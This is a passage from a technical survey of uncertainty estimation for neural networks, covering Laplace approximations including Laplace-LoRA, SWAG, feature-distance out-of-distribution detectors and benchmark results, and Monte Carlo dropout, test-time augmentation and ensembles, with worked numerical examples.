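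The limit can still be very close to 1. With a = 3, the confidence levels off at 0.62 when s² = 100, but at 0.99998 when s² = 0.2. The theorem shows that extreme overconfidence is not inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible confidence, which depends on the size of the weight variances.

The experiments show the same dependence. Kristiadi and colleagues created inputs far from the data by multiplying random-noise images by 2,000. On these, a ten-class CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.7%, or 98.4% after temperature scaling. Last-layer Laplace lowered the average confidence to 17.4%, and the AUROC for telling real images from noise rose from 0.11 to 1.00. But for a network trained on handwritten digits, last-layer Laplace left the confidence on noise at 99.9%. A Kronecker-factored approximation of all layers lowered it to 55.6%. The proof covers only two classes, and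 the digit network shows that last-layer uncertainty may not be enough for ten classes.

The noise test also favours the method somewhat, because Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on unscaled noise images. It is unrealistic too, because a camera could not produce pixel values thousands of times too large. Photographs of house numbers are a more realistic unfamiliar input for the CIFAR-10 network. Last-layer Laplace reduced the average confidence on them from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, compared with 0.961 for temperature scaling. So most of the fall in confidence did little to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

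In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address the remaining overconfidence. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the logit variance grows with the square of the distance δ from the data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. The extension adds infinitely many ReLU features, whose combined effect is calculated with a formula, and these make the variance grow with the cube of δ. The corrected logit then shrinks roughly as 1/√δ, and far from the data all classes become equally probable. A developer can add the extension to an existing Bayesian ReLU network with little extra computation and without reducing the network's predictive power near the data.

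### SWAG: estimating the spread from the training path

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG), which fits a normal distribution to the weights without calculating the curvature. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. If the step size stays fairly large, the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions instead of settling. SWAG saves the weights at intervals and uses their average as the mean of the distribution.

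The method estimates the covariance from each weight's own variance and the deviations of the last K snapshots, which contain information about how weights vary together. In the main tests, it drew 30 weight settings from the distribution, ran the network with each and averaged the probabilities. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network using averages from the training data, so networks that use it need those averages recomputed for each draw.

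A finished network does not include these snapshots, so only someone who can continue training it can apply SWAG post hoc. For ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues trained downloaded networks for ten more passes through the data and saved the weights four times per pass.

On CIFAR-100, one SWAG model had a log loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG therefore came close to the larger ensemble with about a fifth of the training compute. Averaging the weights and then applying temperature scaling often did nearly as well, except when the test images came from a different collection.

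Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, because the training path covers only a tiny part of the space of possible weights. The method is still used. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), for instance, applies it to a model of the forces between atoms.

Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG had lower log loss than a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, while Daxberger and colleagues found that Laplace matched or beat SWAG. The results are compatible because the two groups tested different versions of Laplace. Maddox and colleagues ran the original network with sampled weights, which tends to underfit, while Daxberger and colleagues used the last-layer version with the logit correction. Daxberger and colleagues also found that SWAG with 30 samples took more than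 ten times as long as a plain network to make predictions, while Laplace added almost no time. A developer with only a finished network and its training data therefore has good reason to try last-layer Laplace first.

### Laplace-LoRA for fine-tuned language models

A curvature matrix over all the weights of a 7-billion-weight language model would be far too large to use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune such models, trains far fewer weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applied LoRA to Llama 2 7B, which left about 6 million trainable weights. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, applies a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to these weights after fine-tuning and linearises the model to make predictions.

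They tested Laplace-LoRA on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The largest gain was on the smaller of two versions of Winogrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question. The fine-tuned model was right 67% of the time but had an ECE of 31.2%. Its log loss was 3.15, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both answers even odds. Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE to 2.1% and the log loss to 0.60 with almost the same accuracy. Treating only the last layer's LoRA weights as uncertain left an ECE of 22.8%, although last-layer versions had worked well on images. A diagonal approximation gave no consistent improvement.

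These results did not require held-out labels, which helps when data are scarce. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning, temperature scaling also removed most of the overconfidence. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of the six tasks, but its log loss was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower. On the harder ARC science questions, temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.6% and Laplace-LoRA had 7.5%.

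The method helped less when the subject changed. A model fine-tuned on elementary science questions answered 37% of law questions correctly, with an ECE of 35.2%. Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE to 24.7%, which is still a large gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

More recent work is less favourable to Laplace-LoRA. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) turns fine-tuned weights into a distribution without calculating curvature. It adds random noise of a single size and searches for the largest size that keeps performance on a reference data set within a chosen tolerance.

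*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared this method, Laplace-LoRA and several others on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, including versions that process images. On a standard set of science questions, temperature scaling was about as good as the leading Bayesian methods at every model size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods helped when there were few training examples, but the differences largely disappeared with more. This fits the theory, because more data leave fewer plausible weight settings.

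Laplace-LoRA's results varied between data sets. It did worse than the other Bayesian methods when the model was used to choose which examples people should label next, starting from only ten labelled examples. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that such small training sets gave poor curvature estimates. They consider three other methods the most promising, including one that Samplawski had helped to develop. Two of the three learn the distribution during fine-tuning, so they are not post-hoc.

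Reported memory use also differs widely between fine-tuning and prediction. Yang and colleagues report 1% to 5% more memory for fine-tuning and collecting the curvature, while Samplawski and colleagues found very high memory use during prediction, increasing steeply with model size. Linearised predictions need the derivatives of the logits with respect to all the LoRA weights for each input, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An operator who answers many queries should therefore measure the resources needed for prediction before choosing the method.

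### One peak, an assumed prior and an approximate curvature

The normal distribution approximates the posterior only near one trained solution, but the true posterior may have many separate peaks. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that the distribution's shape comes from expanding the loss only to the quadratic term. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the approximation can be poor where the loss is strongly curved.

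Deep ensembles can reach several peaks of the posterior, while a single Laplace approximation covers only one. In Daxberger and colleagues' tests of OOD detection with CIFAR-10, an ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.922 for last-layer Laplace and 0.921 for the plain network. Last-layer Laplace therefore barely improved OOD detection on this task, though it did improve calibration. A developer who can train several networks can also apply Laplace to each and average the results.

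The assumed prior matters most for unfamiliar inputs. In our example, almost all the logit variance for image B comes from the second weight. The training data contain no information about that weight, so its variance equals the prior variance. If the prior variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the logit variance for image B falls from about 100 to 1.2, and the model's confidence on that image rises from 0.43 to 0.78. Its confidence on image A hardly changes.

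Developers often choose the prior variance by maximizing P(data), the denominator in Bayes' rule, which requires only training data. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it for a network with D weights:

P(data) ≈ exp(−L(w*)) × (2π)^(D/2) × √(det Σ)

Here L must include the prior's normalising constant, which changes with γ². For the second weight in our example, the effects of γ² on the prior and on Σ cancel exactly, so the estimate gives no information about that weight's prior variance. If all weights share one prior variance, its estimate therefore depends on the weights that the data determine. Image B's confidence then depends on the assumption that the unused weights would have been similar in size to those.

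Tuning the prior on a validation set does not solve this problem if the validation images resemble image A, so Kristiadi and colleagues added noise images to the tuning. But a prior chosen with noise may not suit the unfamiliar inputs that a system actually receives. Tuning on a validation set also gives up the advantage of needing no held-out labels.

Finally, the simplified curvature may give a distribution far from the true posterior, even near the peak. Gillis and Trappenberg cite studies that obtained reference posteriors through very computationally intensive sampling and found that approximations requiring less computation often differed substantially from them. Daxberger and colleagues found that one approximate matrix did better on familiar data and another at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates the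 posterior accurately.

The estimated variance can even depend on which weights the network uses to represent a function. For example, a ReLU unit might output b × a × x for a positive input x. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 then give the same outputs. If the data constrain neither weight, the linearised variance is γ²x²(a² + b²), which is 2γ²x² for the first pair and 4.25γ²x² for the second. Miani notes that this dependence can make the Laplace approximation unstable.

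Miani's alternative varies the weights only in directions that leave all the linearised network's training predictions unchanged. This avoids the underfitting. Two algorithms make the method practical for large networks, on which Miani reports better calibration and OOD detection than established methods. In our example, it would fix the first weight and vary only the second. The prior would still determine the size of that variation, and therefore the confidence for image B.

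## What can a model's internal features reveal?

Image B's unusual feature affected the Laplace approximation only through the uncertainty of one weight. Distance and density scores use the features directly. They compare a new input's feature vector with those of the training data, and a vector far from all the training vectors suggests an OOD input. Unlike probes trained on language models' internal states, these scores need no examples of the model's errors.

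### Different features behind the same logits

Suppose the last layer of the three-class image classifier receives two features. It multiplies the first by 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to get the three logits and ignores the second. Image A has features (10, 1) and image B has features (10, 8), so both get logits of 3, 1 and 0. The last layer of a real network might turn 512 features into ten logits, in which case the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the logits.

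*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that feature directions with little variance across the training data help to detect unfamiliar inputs, although these directions may be irrelevant to the choice of class.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. Fitting it takes three steps and no further training of the network:

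1. Compute the feature vector h of every training image.
2. Average the vectors in each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
3. Subtract the class centre from each vector and compute one covariance matrix S from all the differences.

The squared distance from a new vector h to class c is then

d²(h, c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class centre.

In the example, let the first class have its centre at (10, 0), with the other centres much further away. If the two features vary independently with standard deviations of 4 and 1, the formula becomes

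d² = (h₁ − 10)²/16 + h₂²

This gives 1 for image A and 64 for image B, so A is one standard deviation from the centre and B is eight. An image with features (18, 0) would be as far from the centre as B in ordinary distance, but only two standard deviations away, because the first feature varies more.

Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. For two normally distributed features, that threshold is a squared distance of about 6, so image A passes and image B does not. The average squared distance of familiar inputs roughly equals the number of features, so a distance of eight can be ordinary in one network and unusual in another.

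If the training set had a million images with some variation in the second feature, image B's distance would still be eight. But the data would determine the feature's weight almost exactly, and the Laplace approximation's logit variance for image B would fall to nearly zero. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this effect with a last-layer Laplace approximation for three classes. As the training set grew, OOD detection became worse and approached that of the ordinary network.

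The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the feature vectors in each class are normally distributed and that their spread has the same shape in every class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks violate these assumptions. In one strong image classifier, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than they would under a normal distribution, and images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. A plain black image, for example, often activates a network weakly and is therefore scored as familiar. To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring.

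### Nearest neighbours and density models

The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the training feature vectors, usually scaled to length one, and measures the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest of them. With k above 1, a single odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. The method needs far more storage than the Mahalanobis distance. For ImageNet and a network with 2,048 features, it keeps about 2.5 billion numbers, compared with about 6 million for the class centres and covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance uses.

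A density model estimates how common feature vectors like the new one are in the training data. A typical choice is a Gaussian mixture, which adds up one normal distribution per class:

p(h) = Σ_c π_c × N(h; μ_c, S_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c. If all classes have the same size and covariance matrix, and one class centre is much closer than the others, log p(h) is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to that centre. Giving each class its own covariance matrix makes the model more flexible, but Müller and Hein note that such mixtures have worked only in small-scale tests with changes to training, and not as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet.

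A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture model to a network's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores the actual spread of the features. The model described the training data increasingly poorly, but its OOD detection improved steadily. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on its density among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar ones, and a model of the training data estimates only the second density.

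Relative Mahalanobis distance partly addresses this problem. The method fits one more normal distribution to all the training features, ignoring class, and subtracts the squared distance under that distribution from the squared distance to the nearest class.

### Scores that use only the logits

The simplest rival is the maximum-softmax score, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

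log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

and treats low values as a sign of unfamiliarity. For logits of 3, 1 and 0 it is 3.17, and for logits of 103, 101 and 100 it is 103.17, so energy keeps the overall level that softmax discards. Neither score can separate images A and B, however.

Some methods combine evidence from a model's internal features and its outputs. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, and ASH removes some feature values and rescales the rest.

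### Near and far OOD inputs on OpenOOD

Researchers divide OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard comparison and tested about 40 methods, half of them post-hoc. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Earlier studies had often tuned detectors on the test images, so this benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from OOD images, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

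| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

No score performed best on every dataset. ASH was best on ImageNet but worst on CIFAR-10, and plain confidence was hard to beat on near-OOD images. Nearest-neighbour search was much slower than the simple logit scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods relying on stored training features are vulnerable to privacy attacks.

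### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work often reports the share of OOD images that a detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Müller and Hein measured this rate for 44 ImageNet classifiers, averaged over the five OpenOOD collections. Scaling the feature vectors to length one cut the average miss rate of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%, and helped all but three classifiers. The average was 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 52.7% for maximum softmax and 53.0% for energy. The best single result was 17.7%, with a large and very accurate network.

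The weak Mahalanobis results and strong ASH results in the earlier table therefore reflect the network as much as the score. On a Swin Transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average miss rate of 95% for ASH, 58% for maximum softmax, 44% for relative Mahalanobis with scaled features and 39% for its own score. *MahaVar* (2026) is a further refinement that uses how much an input's distances vary between classes.

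How a network is trained affects how well OOD detectors work on it, even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. The top detector in a published ranking may therefore not be the best one for a developer's model, although Krumpl and colleagues found scores based on distances or feature statistics more stable for networks with modern training.

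Results on the usual benchmarks may also overstate how well detectors handle the hardest inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. With the most accurate classifier, the best detector for each collection missed 1% of the iNaturalist plants, 17% of NINCO and 33% of SSB-hard, but 65% of the new images. People had already confused these images with ImageNet classes, so 65% is not an estimate of the miss rate on ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

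In the same test, the best detector missed 21% of Textures, a far-OOD collection, and a smaller share of NINCO, a near-OOD one. One reason may be that Textures contains some pictures of ImageNet classes. Another may be that Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet collections by how hard they were for detectors at the time, so the grouping may not suit newer networks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports a copy of an ImageNet validation image in a far-OOD collection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different flaw, where a benchmark treats a class as near-OOD although the network was trained on it, so a poor score reflects how the test was built rather than how good the detector is.

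### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A distance score can detect a difference between inputs only if that difference is still present at the layer where the score is computed. If an earlier layer had discarded what was unusual about image B, B's features might also have been (10, 1), and no score based on those features could have distinguished B from A. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, describe this as feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same feature vector.

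Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information larger networks lose by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage, yet the classifier still made errors. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult near-OOD collection. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear detector might find differences that a linear one cannot.

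The features may also contain useful information that is hard to find. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD collection from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one collection worsened detection on others, and a developer does not know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

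Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with eight models that match images to text. They compared each image with the ImageNet class names and with a list of other names, and flagged it if the other names fitted better. When a language model generated the list, the average miss rate on their new images was 59%. When the list contained the correct names of the objects, the miss rate fell to 14%. The models' features could therefore distinguish most of the images, but only with the correct names, which a deployed detector does not have.

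DUQ and SNGP are not post-hoc methods, because they train the network under constraints that keep different inputs from ending up too close together in its features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and similar single-pass methods as top-tier for OOD detection with little compute. These methods do not always improve calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Tian and colleagues list an ECE of 0.153 for an ordinary network, 0.090 for SNGP and 0.183 for DUQ.

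### The score depends on the layer

Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later layers to what distinguishes the classes. The original Mahalanobis detector of 2018 computed a distance at every block of layers and took a weighted sum. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression learned these weights from a mixture of familiar and OOD examples, so the combination may work well only for the kind of OOD input in that mixture. Most later versions use only the last layer before the logits.

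Using features from more layers does not reliably improve detection. In the OpenOOD tests, the version that combined layers had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.60 on CIFAR-10, while the last layer alone had 0.84. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, also did poorly on near-OOD images there, but it was among the most consistent detectors in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. Their tests included handwritten digits and artificial images, which probably differ from photographs in the simple patterns that early layers detect.

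### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An input's familiarity does not determine whether the model answers correctly. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores detected OOD images and how well they separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Right against wrong answers, familiar images | Rightly classified against OOD images | Wrongly classified against OOD images |
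|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM was as good as plain confidence at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones, but no better than chance at detecting the classifier's errors on familiar images. Confidence detected many of these errors, but often confused them with OOD images. It can also fail to separate OOD images from familiar images that are ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated ImageNet pictures containing several objects from OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

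Results are worse still for models that predict material properties. In *MOOD* (2026), every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. Using the scores to choose which predictions to withhold gave, on average, only 14% to 37% of the improvement over random withholding that a perfect ranking would have given.

Designers of OOD detectors reply that finding ordinary errors is a different task. Krumpl and colleagues consider it a strength if a detector works equally well whether the classifier was right or wrong, because its score then reflects only how unfamiliar the input is. This is a good reply for inputs from new classes, such as the bird shown to the cat-and-dog classifier. Both possible answers are wrong, so unfamiliarity is strong evidence of an error.

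The reply is less convincing when familiar objects look different. Zhang and colleagues repeated their near-OOD test on ImageNet, this time counting corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes as familiar. AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for maximum softmax. A detector that rejects a blurred picture of a dog as unfamiliar may discard a correct prediction.

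*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats OOD detection and error prediction as complementary and proposes measures that assess both together. Li and colleagues doubt that better scores can solve the underlying problem, because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

The practical option for a developer is to use a distance score alongside a calibrated confidence. Image B's distance is a good reason to send it to a person, but it does not give the probability that the classifier is wrong. Estimating that probability would require labelled images that resemble B.

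## What can be learned by running a model several times?

Unlike distance scores, some methods based on repeated runs do not require access to a network's internal layers or training data. The developer runs the same case several times with a slight change each time and treats disagreement between the outputs as a warning. Sampling several answers from a language model is another version of this idea.

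### What changes between runs

On each run, Monte Carlo dropout switches off each unit in the chosen layers with probability r, the dropout rate, and divides the remaining values by 1 − r to keep their expected total the same. The prediction is the average of the outputs across runs. DropConnect removes individual connections instead of whole units. A developer can also add small random numbers to the weights, or draw all the weights from a fitted distribution, as SWAG does.

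Test-time augmentation changes the input, so it also works with a model that a customer can only query. The developer flips, rotates or crops an image and runs each version. If the output is a map, such as an outline of blood vessels, the developer reverses each flip or rotation before comparing the maps pixel by pixel. The changes must not alter the correct answer. A flipped picture of a dog still shows a dog, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

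Deep ensembles are the usual standard of comparison for these methods, although each member needs its own full training run. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten. Separately trained members tend to reach different good solutions, while dropout passes all stay close to one. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this difference to explain why ensembles give better uncertainty estimates.

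| Method | What varies | Runs in the studies below | Usual meaning of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are active | 5 to 500 passes | The training data leave the weights uncertain |
| Test-time augmentation | The input | 6 versions | The answer depends on details that should not matter |
| Deep ensemble | The whole training run | 2 to 10 networks | The training data allow different solutions |

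### Splitting the entropy

An uncertain average can come from runs that are each uncertain or from runs that disagree. A standard formula separates the two sources for M runs with probability lists p₁ to p_M and average p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/M) × Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

H is entropy, measured here in bits, so an even choice between two classes has an entropy of one bit. The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy of the runs as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

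| Run 1 | Run 2 | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

In the first two rows, the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is one bit. In the first row, both runs give (0.5, 0.5), so each has an entropy of one bit and disagreement contributes nothing. In the second, the runs give (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has zero entropy and the whole bit comes from disagreement. This contribution from disagreement is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing which run produced an answer reduces uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the run removes all of the uncertainty in the second row and none in the first.

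### Comparisons with deep ensembles

Hofman and colleagues compared a plain network with a deep ensemble, and with dropout and DropConnect run for 100 passes each. On ImageNet, the AUROC for telling familiar images from far-OOD ones was 0.779 for the plain network, 0.780 for dropout, 0.773 for DropConnect and 0.820 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD images, dropout scored lower than the plain network (0.838 against 0.872) and the ensemble scored higher (0.901).

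Dropout did not help with selective prediction either. On ImageNet, the average accuracy over all answer rates was 0.921 with dropout, 0.927 with the plain network and 0.935 with the ensemble. The dropout rate of 0.5 may be part of the reason, because other researchers found that much lower rates worked better on the same data sets.

Test-time augmentation outperformed an ensemble of five networks in a small medical study. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs and measured how well each method ranked wrong pixels as more uncertain than right ones. Using six flipped or rotated versions of each image gave an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.833 for the ensemble. Augmentation took 0.86 seconds per image and the ensemble took 3.90. Most errors were at vessel edges and thin tips, where the network's predictions often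 changed when the image was rotated.

The comparison with dropout is less clear. Maganti reports an AUROC of 0.722 for 30 dropout passes in the main results but 0.838 for 30 passes in a later test, and doesn't explain the difference. At 0.838, dropout is about as good as the ensemble but still worse than augmentation. Maganti also used dropout in only one place, just before the network's last layer, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe evidence that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout a network.

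The test set had only 20 images, and Maganti measured disagreement by variance for augmentation but by mutual information for dropout. Maganti also assigned a single ordinary run an AUROC of 0.5, which treats it as containing no information about errors. But pixels with a predicted probability near 0.5 are natural candidates for errors, so Maganti should have compared the methods with the network's ordinary confidence. The results are a good reason to try augmentation on similar images, but they do not show how much the extra runs add.

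### How many runs are enough?

More runs reduce the chance variation in the estimate. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation measured from M runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 24% for ten runs, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200.

Ranking errors may require fewer runs than measuring the spread accurately. In Maganti's test, the AUROC was 0.811 with five passes, 0.836 with ten and 0.838 with 30. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class models, used 200 dropout passes and found no significant change with 50 or 500. Ten passes are therefore a reasonable starting point for ranking, and a developer can check whether adding passes changes the order of the cases. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that dropout often needs more passes than methods that use more computation in training.

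Estimates of mutual information are also biased when there are few runs. Suppose each run is equally likely to give (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the true mutual information is one bit. Two runs are equally likely to agree, which gives an estimate of zero, or differ, which gives one bit, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits. The average rises to 0.83 bits with five runs and 0.98 with 30. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) reduce this bias by recomputing the estimate with each run left out in turn. The correction requires no extra runs, but it is approximate and may fail when there are few runs.

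### Disagreement depends on the perturbation

The size and type of the perturbation affect the spread. If a developer adds independent noise with a small standard deviation σ to every input value, the standard deviation of an output is approximately

σ × the length of the output's gradient

The gradient is how steeply the output changes with each input value. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the spread without making the model's answers less reliable.

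Images A and B from the earlier example show why the type of perturbation matters. Their last-layer features were (10, 1) and (10, 8), and the last layer gave the second feature zero weight. If dropout acts on these features, switching off the second changes neither image's logits, and switching off the first sets all three logits to zero for both. Last-layer dropout therefore gives A and B the same spread.

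Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every last-layer weight gives each logit a standard deviation of 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B. B's is larger because the noise also changes the unused weight, which lets B's unusual feature affect the logits. Dropout in earlier layers or changes to the image might also separate A from B, depending on how the network computes its features. The members of an ensemble learn different features, so they can also disagree about B for that reason.

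All runs of one trained network also share what it failed to learn. Maganti describes a pixel that the network gives a 5% probability of being part of a vessel. Thirty dropout passes might give values between 3% and 8%, so every pass classifies the pixel as background and the disagreement is small. If the pixel is part of a thin vessel, the network is wrong with high confidence, and the repeated runs give little warning. Training several networks separately may remove an error that came from one network's random start, but all members of an ensemble can still learn the same mistake from wrong labels.

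### Is the dropout spread a Bayesian posterior?

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that running a model repeatedly with dropout on approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior. In this interpretation, training with dropout fits a simplified distribution over the weights, and each run uses one draw from it.

The best-known objection is that this distribution does not necessarily narrow as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a proof that duplicating every training example, even a thousand times, leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A Bayesian posterior would narrow because each copy would count as a new observation. The case is somewhat contrived, as the paper acknowledges, since copies contain no new information, but the dropout rate also stays the same when the additional examples are new.

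*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analyses a very simple network in which K equal units add up to predict a value y. For large K, the standard deviation of its dropout predictions is approximately

|y| × √(r / ((1 − r) × K))

With 100 units and a value of 10, this is 1.0 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.33 at a rate of 0.1. If the value is 100, both figures are ten times as large. The formula does not include the number of training examples or the noise in them.

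*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) adds that dropout on two weights always gives a distribution of four separate points, one for each combination of on and off. The distribution therefore has several peaks even if the true posterior has only one.

The dropout rate also matters in full-sized networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best for every network trained on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where the researchers used 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that dropout estimates were also unstable when training length or network size changed. Developers may choose the rate for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, describes a rate of 12.5% that maximised accuracy.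 Gillis and Trappenberg mention versions that learn the dropout distribution, but these change how the network is trained.

### Useful rankings without a faithful posterior

The argument for dropout is that many uses require only a good ranking of cases by uncertainty. If wrong answers usually have a larger spread than right ones, a hospital can refer the cases with the largest spread to a doctor. Multiplying every spread by ten would not change which cases it refers. If the hospital also needs intervals, it can use labelled examples to rescale the spread, as in conformal prediction.

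This is a sound defence of using dropout as a score, but the score's usefulness has to be tested. It should be compared with the confidence from a single run, which takes less compute. Dropout did not beat that confidence in the selective prediction tests by Hofman and colleagues. Dropout can also rank cases less well if it distorts the differences between them. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) reports that dropout gave more uncertainty than an ensemble where uncertainty was low and less where it was high. Adding dropout also made the predictions worse.

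### Does the entropy split separate two kinds of uncertainty?

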